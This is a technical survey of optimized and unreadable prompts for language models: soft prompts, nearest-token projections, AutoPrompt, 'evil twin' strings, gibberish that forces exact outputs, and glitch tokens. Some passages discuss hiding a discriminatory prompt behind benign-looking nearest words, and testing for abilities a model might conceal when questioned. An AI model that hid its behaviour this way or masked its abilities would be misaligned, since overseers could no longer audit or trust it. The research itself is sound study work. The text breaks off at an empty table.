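| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |

The optimized vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as the word vectors, so length explains little of the 33-fold difference in activation. They were also far from any word, with an average similarity of 0.124 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit" in BERT's embedding space. If all 30,522 embeddings pointed in random directions, the one nearest to an arbitrary vector would have a similarity of roughly 0.15, so the optimized vectors were no closer to a word than expected by chance.

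The nearest word also provides almost no information about the neuron. For 99.7 percent of the neurons, a different word activated the neuron most. For one neuron in the last layer, the three nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". A reader might well conclude that the neuron detects contradictions, although the highest similarity is only 0.19.

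Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words can't explain single neurons, since the best word reaches only 3 percent of the activation that a free vector can. But a large gap can arise even if a neuron tracks a concept very well. Suppose a neuron's activation is w · x, where w is the weight vector and x is the input vector. Among inputs of a given length, the one that points in the direction of w gives the highest activation. A word vector of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.15 to w reaches 15 percent of that maximum. If the vectors for "sofa" and "couch" both do so and all words unrelated to furniture score close to zero, the neuron is a good furniture detector for text, even though its best input vector is very different from the one for "sofa".

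Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs from an uninterpretable part of the embedding space, a common problem with unconstrained optimization of images. They suggest adding a penalty that pulls the vector toward the region where word embeddings lie. Without such a penalty, the vectors show how a neuron can be activated, but no text produces them as input to BERT, so they are weak evidence about the concept the neuron represents when the model processes language.

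### Optimizing for hundreds of neurons

The same program found vectors near real words when it optimized for many neurons at once. Baeumel and colleagues ran each of 100 words through BERT and picked the k neurons that responded most strongly to it, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word. They then searched for a vector that maximized the average activation of those neurons.

| Neurons in the group | Nearest word is the original word | Original word is among the 20 nearest |
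|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2% |
| 100 | 48% | 63% |
| 250 | 67% | 75% |
| 450 | 65% | 68% |

For the group of 250 neurons chosen with "crowd", the words nearest the optimized vector were "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". When the search did not find the original word, the nearest tokens were often random words and symbols. The advantage of free vectors also shrank, and with 450 neurons the optimized vector activated the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the word did.

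The researchers suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. But they used the word to choose the neurons, so the target already contained much information about it. The result may mainly show how much information a search needs to recover a word. As in the attempt to make BERT "dream", the search recovers a word far better with hundreds of target numbers than with one.

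### Soft prompts

Free vectors can also adapt a model to a practical task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A soft prompt is a short sequence of these vectors placed alongside the embeddings of an ordinary text. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the vectors. It optimizes the model's performance on a set of examples instead of one neuron's activation.

Because soft prompts sit where an instruction would normally go, it is tempting to read them as instructions by replacing each vector with its nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while also pulling the vectors toward a text of their choice:

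loss = loss on the task + γ · average squared distance to the text's embeddings

With γ at 0.01, the experiment used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile. The table shows the average accuracy with and without the pull, and how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the chosen text |
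|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The words nearest to one prompt, which sorted news stories with 89.2 percent accuracy, formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. For a prompt that rated films, the nearest words formed a line of program code that keeps a number within limits. The nearest words could also contradict the task, as in the researchers' illustration of a sentiment classifier whose nearest words are an instruction to flip the sentiment. When the researchers pulled the vectors toward a correct description of the task, accuracy dropped by roughly 1.5 percent, about as much as with irrelevant text.

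The match was poor for prompts of four tokens but nearly perfect for prompts of about 14 tokens or more. Accuracy fell less in larger models. On two-class film reviews, it dropped by 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2 percent in the largest.

Many vectors share the same nearest token, and all of them project to it. Khashabi and colleagues measured closeness by the dot product. Doubling a vector doubles its dot product with every token, so the nearest token stays the same while the model receives a different input. They prove more generally that infinitely many soft prompts project to any given text under nearly all projection methods. The model's many layers can turn small differences between these vectors into very different behaviour.

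Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could hide a harmful prompt this way. A soft prompt for ranking job applicants might discriminate against a minority while its nearest words describe a fair procedure.

### What the nearest words usually show

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately looked for misleading prompts and started each search from the chosen text, so their results don't show what the nearest words of an ordinary soft prompt look like. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, examined ordinary soft prompts for six models, with vectors that started out as randomly chosen tokens. After training, between 84 and 100 percent of the vectors in each model were still nearest to their starting token, so reading the nearest words mostly returns those random tokens. This happened even though the vectors in five of the models had moved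 a long way, with a median similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34 to where they began.

A soft prompt's final position depends on its starting position, because good soft prompts exist in many parts of the embedding space. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, trained 20-vector prompts for a small Llama model from different starting regions, including some far from the model's usual inputs. Many of the vectors that started far away stayed there. These prompts took longer to train but worked equally well.

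*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes prompts of one to three vectors that help a model detect objects in pictures. Replacing each vector with its nearest text token, or with the nearest embedding of an image patch, kept most of the improvement. By contrast, Patel and colleagues report that soft prompts for text tasks lose all their benefit when nearest tokens replace the vectors.

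The difference may come partly from the very short prompts. All the vectors started as the token for a space, and their nearest text tokens stayed close to that token, so some of the benefit may not require a precise vector. Image patches also have continuous embeddings, which fill some of the gaps between text tokens. When the request didn't include the object's name, the nearest patches showed the object.

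### Attempts to put a soft prompt into words

Patel and colleagues require a readable prompt to be both faithful, meaning its words have the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable, meaning people can understand it. Restricting the search to real tokens makes a prompt faithful by definition, so they searched over real tokens for a two-class film review task and added a penalty for high perplexity.

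| Objective | Accuracy | Five-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| Low perplexity only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 10 points without making the prompt meaningful. Accuracy in the last row is at chance, as expected from a search that didn't take the task into account. The experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity, but perplexity was a poor measure of readability here. The search may also have missed clear prompts that work well.

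Other researchers keep the vectors and try to describe in words what they encode. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduces InSPEcT, which copies the model's internal representations of a soft prompt into a second run, where the model writes a description of the task. Soft prompts that worked better generally gave more accurate descriptions.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, 2026) trained a separate translator on pairs of soft prompts and written instructions. For a sentiment task, the translator produced a correct instruction to label film reviews as positive or negative. But for a similar task with five grades, it produced an instruction to sort messages into invitations, retweets and information.

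They then used the translations as prompts on new tasks and measured how much the model's output overlapped with the correct output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.7. The translations scored 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' score, and InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 percent. A better translator might not close much of this gap, because the original written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. The soft prompts were trained on 450 examples per task, so they could contain much that a short instruction leaves out, such as the exact form of the answers.

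A fluent description can also depend little on the vectors. In the object detection study, the researchers had the model describe the objects with the soft prompt in place and turned the descriptions into a written instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 on a 100-point detection scale, compared with 12.2 for the same procedure without the soft prompt.

Sometimes a real word shares part of a vector's effect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained the embedding of a new word so that asking Gemma 3 4B for "a ___ answer" produced a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, a word that affects the model's behaviour although people would not see the connection.

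### Reading a prompt through its effects

Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied one soft prompt by examining how it changes the model's output. They used two versions of a 20-billion-parameter model, one from before reinforcement learning on mathematics (the student) and one from after (the teacher). They trained a 256-vector prompt on the teacher's solutions so that the student would solve problems as the teacher does.

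They measured the effect by giving every model the same written solutions to 100 new problems and comparing the probabilities for each next token. The KL divergence between teacher and student was 0.225 without the soft prompt and 0.030 with it.

share of the gap closed = 1 − (KL with the prompt / KL without it)

| Addition to the student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 86.8% |
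| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer version, with a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| Instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| Higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

Where the soft prompt changed the probabilities most, it made "But", "Check" and question marks more likely, and "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks less likely. With the prompt, the student tends to check a result before moving on, as the teacher does.

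They also blocked some of the ways the soft prompt could influence the answer. The prompt kept 80 percent of its benefit when only the answer tokens could draw on it, and 33 percent when only the input tokens could. It therefore acts mostly while the model writes the answer, and less by changing how the model processes the input.

In this model, the trained vectors had a similarity of 0.999 to the random tokens they started from, but those tokens closed only 2 percent of the gap. An input can therefore point in almost the same direction as real tokens and have a very different effect.

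Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not contain a message that can be put into words, though they describe its main effect in words quite well. They did not get the same behaviour from an instruction, but they tried only a few short ones. A search over texts of 256 tokens, or a prompt with worked solutions, would be a fairer comparison. Scores also depend partly on matching the teacher's choice of words, which an instruction to check one's work does not specify. The detailed results come from a single soft prompt.

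### Prompt length as a measure of accessibility

Any text of n tokens is also a sequence of n vectors, so the best soft prompt of length n can't do worse than the best text of that length, and it may do much better. If no soft prompt of that length can make a model do something, no text of that length should be able to either.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses this freedom to measure how accessible a behaviour is:

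distance = the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold

When no threshold is obvious, Nordby looks for the point where adding more vectors stops helping. The table shows the loss on two tasks for the smallest model tested, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

| Vectors | Repeating one token | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
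| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 512 | | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | | 0.995 |

Four soft prompt vectors are enough to make the model repeat a token, while chess predictions improve with up to about 512 vectors. Even then the model struggles to produce legal moves, and Nordby suspects that the vectors mostly improve surface features such as the format. Soft prompts did not improve ordinary text prediction, which the model had already been trained to do.

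Nordby proposes such tests for dangerous abilities that a model might hide when questioned in words. A short distance would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show that anyone could trigger the behaviour with text. A long distance would be reassuring only if the search worked well. In a pathfinding task, 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16 in two of the three models, probably because Nordby had too little computing power to finish the training.

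## Unreadable prompts that language models act on

A prompt made of real tokens can be as hard to read as a soft prompt and still work better than a clear request. Searches for such prompts optimize the probability that the model does something specific, such as recall a fact, write a particular sentence or answer as it would answer another prompt.

### Prompts for recalling facts

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to know what BERT and its relative RoBERTa had learned before being trained for a specific task. These models fill in blanks, so a researcher can test them with a film review followed by "this movie was ___". If the model does badly, another wording might have worked better, so a hand-written prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model has learned. A search for better wordings can raise that bound.

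AutoPrompt puts the same few tokens after every review. It chooses them with a greedy token-swap search that maximizes the probability of the right answers on labeled examples. The best prompt for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". With it, the model classified 91.4 percent of reviews correctly, up from 85.2 percent with the hand-written prompt. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2 to 82.3 percent. On factual questions, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the right answer 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent for the best earlier single prompts.

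Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, applied the method to two small decoder models from the OPT family. One prompt it found for naming the continent of a place is "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", where X is the place and Y is the answer. This prompt works better than "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". The string has some meaning, since it contains a continent and an equals sign, a little like a sample answer. It may also favour "Antarctica" as the answer, which would help if many places in the test are there.

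The table shows averages over 24 kinds of facts for the larger model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 28.8% | 400 |
| Five tokens found by search | 46.1% | 30,300 |
| Soft prompt of five vectors | 58.0% | |

The search learned from up to 1,000 known facts of each kind, which the people writing prompts did not use. Some of its advantage may come from learning which answers are common.

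Kervadec and colleagues also compared which hidden units the prompts activate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. When two human prompts activated similar units, they tended to produce the same answers (a correlation of 0.60 in the larger model). Between human and searched prompts, this correlation was 0.13. The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use the model's circuits for language, but call this evidence preliminary. Human prompts for the same kind of fact also share words such as "continent", which would increase their overlap even if the model processed all prompts the same way.

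### Garbled requests or accidents

An unreadable prompt could work because it is a garbled version of a sensible request, which the model can interpret much as people read text full of typos. It could also work by exploiting an accident of one model's weights. A garbled request, unlike a prompt that relies on such an accident, should also work on other models and should often still work with a token removed.

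Neither test is perfect, because models trained on similar text may share some accidental quirks, and a short request can depend on every word even if it is clear.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that have the same effect as a given readable prompt. They measured the difference between two prompts by the KL divergence of the model's answers:

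KL = average of [log P(answer | original prompt) − log P(answer | new prompt)]

The average is over answers that the model writes to the original prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the new prompt, so minimizing the KL means making those answers as probable as possible under the new prompt. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each original prompt and used greedy token-swap search to search for such a new prompt. For comparison, they had GPT-4 guess the original prompt from the same answers.

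| Original prompt | Optimized string | KL of the string | KL of GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" | 4.4 | 16.3 |
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" | 3.7 | 19.4 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. Its guess for the second prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the request for two ways. A KL of 3.7 is also an imperfect match, since the original prompt makes its answers about 40 times as probable as the string does.

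Searches that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess in 92 percent of cases, and searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it in 54 percent. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse in most cases. Removing the tokens not found in English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000, made no significant difference, so the scraps of other languages are not essential.

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings optimized on the model Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers fit the original prompts. Vicuna-7B earned the top rating for 71 strings, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, so the strings don't work only because of quirks specific to Vicuna. But this test is much looser than the KL divergence, because the strings often contain the main words of the request, such as "aerate soil", and a model can earn the top rating by guessing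 what the user wants.

The researchers also shuffled the tokens of each prompt and string. If a string is a loose collection of keywords, shuffling should matter less for it than for a sentence. The results depended on the model.

| Model | Pairs in which shuffling changed the original's effect more than the string's |
|---|---|
| Pythia (seven sizes) | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 97% |
| Gemma 2B | 63–84% |
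| Vicuna-7B | 39–52% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% |

To test whether the model relies on only a few keywords and ignores the rest, the researchers replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the answers more for the optimized strings than for the original prompts, so the odd tokens do affect the answers. They may fine-tune details. The search adjusts every token to match the exact wording of 100 answers, whereas an ordinary sentence contains words such as "the" that add little.

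### Gibberish that yields a chosen sentence

Making a model write one exact sentence is harder. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that would do this, with 200 target texts each from Wikipedia, news headlines and company emails. They counted a prompt as successful only if the output contained the exact target text.

| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails |
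|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short targets were much easier. The success rate for targets of up to 10 tokens was 91 percent with Vicuna-7B and 71 percent with Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20 percent with Vicuna-7B and below 10 percent with Llama 2 7B. Longer prompts also helped. Increasing the prompt length from 20 to 30 tokens raised the Wikipedia result for Llama 2 7B from 40 to 67 percent.

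Cherepanova and Zou also found that more predictable collections of text were easier to elicit, though they found no clear trend for individual texts. For strings of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. This is partly because 20-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of all 30-token strings. The researchers turned off random sampling, so each prompt has only one output, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 10^45 times as many 30-token strings as 20-token prompts. If the target is an ordinary sentence, the prompt only has to supply what the model would not have predicted by itself.

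The successful prompts contain recognizable hints. One that made Vicuna-7B write "Porrorchis is a genus of worms belonging to the family Plagiorhynchidae" includes "family", "genus" and "Pororno". On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens come from the target, and prompts with more of them were no more likely to succeed. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appear in the targets. Such tokens presumably steer the model toward the right kind of text. One failed prompt, meant to produce a sentence about an album by the Russian group Glukoza, instead produced one about an album of the same name by a different Russian band.

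The prompts break very easily. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70 percent of the successful ones fail, and deleting the punctuation from prompts for Llama 2 made 97 percent fail. This looks like an accident of the model, but the test is also very strict, because one different word in the output counts as a failure. A damaged prompt might fail the test and still produce a sentence about worms. The results suggest that the output's topic comes from meaningful hints in the prompt, while its exact wording depends on a delicate fit between the prompt and one model.

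### Translating sentences into "unnatural language"

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that such strings can have a meaning that many models understand. They searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences from which models can recover the original:

best string x = the one with the highest sum of log P(original sentence | x, instruction to restore it)

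The sum covers two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, so a string can't score well by exploiting only one of them. The search starts with the words of the sentence in random order, with exclamation marks inserted. It then greedily swaps tokens to improve the string, with both models proposing swaps. For example, one original sentence is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its garbled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do)" and later contains "seastar", "5", "14" and "arms" among scraps of code.

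The researchers then tested whether models could answer plain questions about the garbled texts. One set has 100 statements about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. A model could still do well by repeating an unusual word from the text, since a question such as "Which company launched the product?" needs only a name. The second set therefore has 100 easy arithmetic problems whose answers don't appear in the text.

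The control was the starting point of the search, the shuffled words with exclamation marks. It contains every word of the original, so a model that only picks out keywords should do at least as well on it as on the optimized string.

| Model | Statements: original / shuffled / optimized | Arithmetic: original / shuffled / optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 89 / 55 / 93% | 85 / 20 / 42% |
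| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96 / 40 / 86% | 63 / 12 / 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 / 29 / 63% | 58 / 18 / 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 / 35 / 65% | 97 / 21 / 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 / 73 / 93% | 100 / 38 / 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 / 73 / 93% | 91 / 32 / 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98 / 61 / 88% | 95 / 25 / 53% |

The optimized strings did better than the shuffled words in every case, including with five models not used in the search. The search must therefore have added information about how the words belong together, and other models can use that information. But much of the meaning was lost, since GPT-4o solved 95 percent of the original problems and only 53 percent of the garbled ones.

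A second control is less convincing because deleting tokens can make a problem impossible to solve. Duan and colleagues kept only the 30, 50 or 70 percent of tokens that most influenced the model, with or without random filler. Llama 3 70B then solved at most 28 percent of the problems, compared with 75 percent for the optimized strings. In the published example, even the version with 70 percent of the tokens lacks the number 14, whereas the optimized string contains all three numbers.

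The strings also depend heavily on the original words. When the researchers banned those words from the search, the results were much worse. They acknowledge that the strings are not fully unnatural. So "unnatural language" may be closer to a heavily damaged copy of the original sentence than to a separate code.

The researchers removed one token at a time from the garbled arithmetic problems and measured how much the final internal state of Llama 3 8B changed. Removing a token from the original sentence usually changed it more than removing any other token, which suggests that the model largely filters out the noise. The model's internal states for the garbled and original texts also became more alike as it processed the question, but this is weaker evidence of understanding because both inputs end with the same question.

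### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also used garbled instructions to train models to follow instructions. They took 1,000 instructions with good answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced the shortened versions with optimized strings, but kept the answers readable. The resulting chatbots won 47 to 52 percent of comparisons against those trained on the readable instructions, depending on the base model.

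The answers alone teach a model a great deal, however, as a test on a mix of question-answering benchmarks showed.

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Garbled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The garbled instructions gave 76 to 100 percent of the improvement that readable instructions gave over no instructions. For the two smaller models, readable instructions gave an improvement of only 2 to 4 points. The experiment did not test instructions with shuffled words, so keywords alone might explain the result.

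Models can get better at reading garbled text. After training on garbled arithmetic problems, four models solved an average of 31.8 percent of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6 percent after training on the readable versions. The same search produced both the training and test problems, so the models may partly have learned patterns specific to that search.

### Readable prompts about something else

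A prompt can also be fluent but seem unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, rituals or an invented persona. They filtered out any that contained words related to the task, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. They tested 24 candidates on labeled questions, had the language model write variations of the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

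The table compares average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The general prompts are well-known ones, such as an instruction to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimizes prompts for a given task.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
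| Qwen3.5 27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

These prompts transferred poorly to other models and tasks. Qwen3.5 0.8B solved 37.8 percent of grade-school arithmetic problems with prompts optimized for OLMo, compared with 53.2 percent with prompts optimized for Qwen. OLMo solved 89.7 percent of the arithmetic problems with prompts optimized for arithmetic, but only 14.2 percent with prompts optimized for medical questions. The medical questions are multiple choice, so the prompts optimized for them may have led to answers in the wrong form.

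The format of the answers may also explain much of the improvement. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 percent with gibberish that kept just enough English to specify the answer format, 54 percent with the readable prompts, and 41 percent with the best general prompt. With some general prompts, it scored below 55 percent on grade-school arithmetic. That is implausibly low for a model of its size in 2026 and suggests that the answers were often cut off or in the wrong format.

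Gibberish did much worse at making the model always choose the first option. Qwen3.5 27B chose it for 57 percent of the science questions with gibberish, 92 percent with a direct command and nearly 100 percent with readable spurious prompts. The spurious prompts never stated the goal, but they were related to it in meaning because Batorski and colleagues had asked for prompts about being first. When the goal was to answer every arithmetic problem with a prime number, the spurious prompts worked only 15 percent of the time with this model, compared with 66 percent for a direct command.

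### Why the best prompt can look odd even to an ideal predictor

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect predictor can have a best prompt that looks wrong, so the oddness of these prompts need not come from a flaw in language models. The paper studies sequences of coin flips, where one can calculate the ideal prediction and try every possible prompt.

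Suppose that all the training sequences come from two coins. One lands heads 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and both are equally common. A user wants the predictor to continue as if it had the first coin, and may show it five flips. The obvious prompt is a typical sample, with three or four heads. But the predictor uses the prompt only to work out which coin it has. A head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and a tail is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely. By Bayes' rule,

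odds in favour of the first coin = 3.5^(number of heads) × 0.375^(number of tails)

The last column of the table is for a different predictor, trained on sequences from coins with every possible bias, all equally common. Its predicted chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2).

| Prompt | How often the 70% coin gives this many heads | Odds for the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads | Prediction if every bias was equally common |
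|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHH | 17% | 525 to 1 | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| HHTHH | 36% | 56 to 1 | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| HTHHT | 31% | 6 to 1 | 62.9% | 57.1% |

With only two possible coins, the best prompt is five heads, even though the 70 percent coin produces this less often than either of the other results. If the coin could have any bias, five heads would make the predictor predict far too many heads, and four heads and a tail would work better. Someone who saw only the prompt of five heads could easily conclude that the user wanted nothing but heads, because understanding the prompt requires knowing what the predictor was trained on.

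The same reasoning can apply to gibberish, because the odds depend only on a ratio of probabilities. Suppose a garbled string containing "wiki" has a probability of 10^−60 in encyclopedias and 10^−66 in emails. It is practically impossible in both, but a million times more likely in encyclopedias, so an ideal predictor would continue with an encyclopedia entry. A real language model is trained on hardly any such text. Training therefore doesn't ensure that it gets these ratios right, and it may continue the string differently from an ideal predictor.

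The coin example also shows why the exact form of an optimized prompt may mean little. A prompt of four heads and no tails gives a prediction of 69.7 percent, almost the same as five heads. When Wenliang and colleagues chose prompts using a limited sample of flips, the best-scoring prompt often changed from one sample to the next. They found the same problem with film reviews, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many candidate prompts for smaller models. With 250 reviews, the search rarely found the best candidate, and it needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. The best candidate did not always express the same sentiment as the reviews it was meant to predict.

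Examples of expert behaviour are not always the best prompt either. The researchers trained predictors on players of varying skill in a game where a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The prompts that led to the highest winnings mostly showed a player staying with the machine that paid out. They worked better than samples of expert play and matched their results at a quarter of the length.

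If a prompt works by changing which source the model expects, a program can search for the right source instead of testing prompts on the model. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, tried this with small models trained on coin-like sequences and on sequences where each token depends on the one before. Their program first lets the model write many sequences without a prompt and uses the token frequencies to estimate which sources it expects. It then looks for prompt frequencies that favour the sources most likely to produce the desired output. For coin-like sequences, each source gets the weight

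weight = (α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + …)^m

where α is the share of each token in the prompt, p is its probability under the source, and m is the length of the prompt. With the two coins and five flips, a prompt of heads only favours the 70 percent coin by 525 to 1, as before. If the program instead draws each flip with a 70 percent chance of heads, the ratio of the weights is only about 8 to 1.

This search needs no further runs of the model, whereas greedy token-swap search runs it in every round. Baker and colleagues found that their method did much better on some tasks. One of these was writing balanced brackets after a six-token prompt, where one version found the best possible prompt every time. Greedy token-swap search matched or beat their method on the coin-like sequences and on brackets with 50-token prompts. For these small models, the researchers had defined all the possible sources themselves,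 which nobody can do for the text that a large language model learns from.

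## Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Some optimized strings look strange because they contain one of the few vocabulary tokens that hardly appear in the model's training text. The model responds erratically to these anomalous tokens, also called glitch tokens, so a string that contains one may reflect missing data more than the search's target.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, describe finding such tokens by accident. They were looking for prompts that make a GPT model produce a chosen word, using a program that adjusted the prompt's embeddings while pulling them toward real tokens. To see how the tokens are arranged, they sorted all 50,257 token embeddings into clusters and found the token nearest to each cluster's centre. Most clusters had a clear theme, but the same few odd strings kept turning up near the centres,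 including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", each with a leading space.

ChatGPT wrote "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" when asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions responded with evasions ("I can't hear you"), insults ("You're a jerk") and remarks such as "They're not going to be happy about this." Sometimes it spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter.

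Rumbelow and Watkins also gave three older models some examples of correct repetition and then a new string to repeat.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models had little trouble with nonsense strings because the tokenizer splits them into familiar pieces, but it passes an anomalous token to the model as a single unfamiliar unit.

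Researchers tested the whole vocabulary on GPT-3 and ChatGPT and found 374 tokens that the models struggled to repeat. They classed 241 of them as "merely confused". Many of these are word fragments that a model completes, turning "bsite" into "website", for example. The other 133 caused the bizarre answers.

### How a token ends up untrained

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often from different text. A username that occurs often enough in the tokenizer's text becomes a single token. The developer Simon Willison gives the example of " davidjl", which GPT-4 read as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token probably comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upward, one number per post. SolidGoldMagikarp was another of the forum's most active members.

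Posts that contain only a number don't help a model learn language, so OpenAI probably filtered them out of the training text. The usernames then almost disappeared from the text but stayed in the vocabulary.

During training, the embedding of an input token gets a gradient only when the token occurs. The embedding of an absent token therefore stays near its random starting value. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction δ at each step:

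length after T steps = starting length · (1 − δ)^T

If δ is 1 in 100,000, an unused embedding retains 37 percent of its length after 100,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 500,000. In GPT-J, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 from the average of all embeddings, compared with a typical distance of 1.0.

GPT-2 is different because it uses the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. Each training step lowers the predicted probability of the tokens that did not come next, so the embeddings of unused tokens also move, all in a similar direction. This may be why the anomalous tokens in GPT-2 XL are among the farthest from the average embedding, though in GPT-2 small they are among the closest.

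### Finding the tokens in a model's weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use these effects to find anomalous tokens automatically. If a model has a separate table for input tokens, they look for unusually short embeddings. If one table serves both purposes, they average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and call this average u. They then calculate how far each embedding e points away from it:

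distance = 1 − (e · u) / (length of e × length of u)

A distance near zero means that a token's embedding has moved in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

They then test the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary with three prompts that make repetition very easy. One prompt shows the same token as input and output many times in a row and then asks for the output once more. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more. When they ran this test on nearly the whole vocabulary of the language model OLMo, the suspicious 2 percent contained 92 percent of the tokens that failed.

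| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
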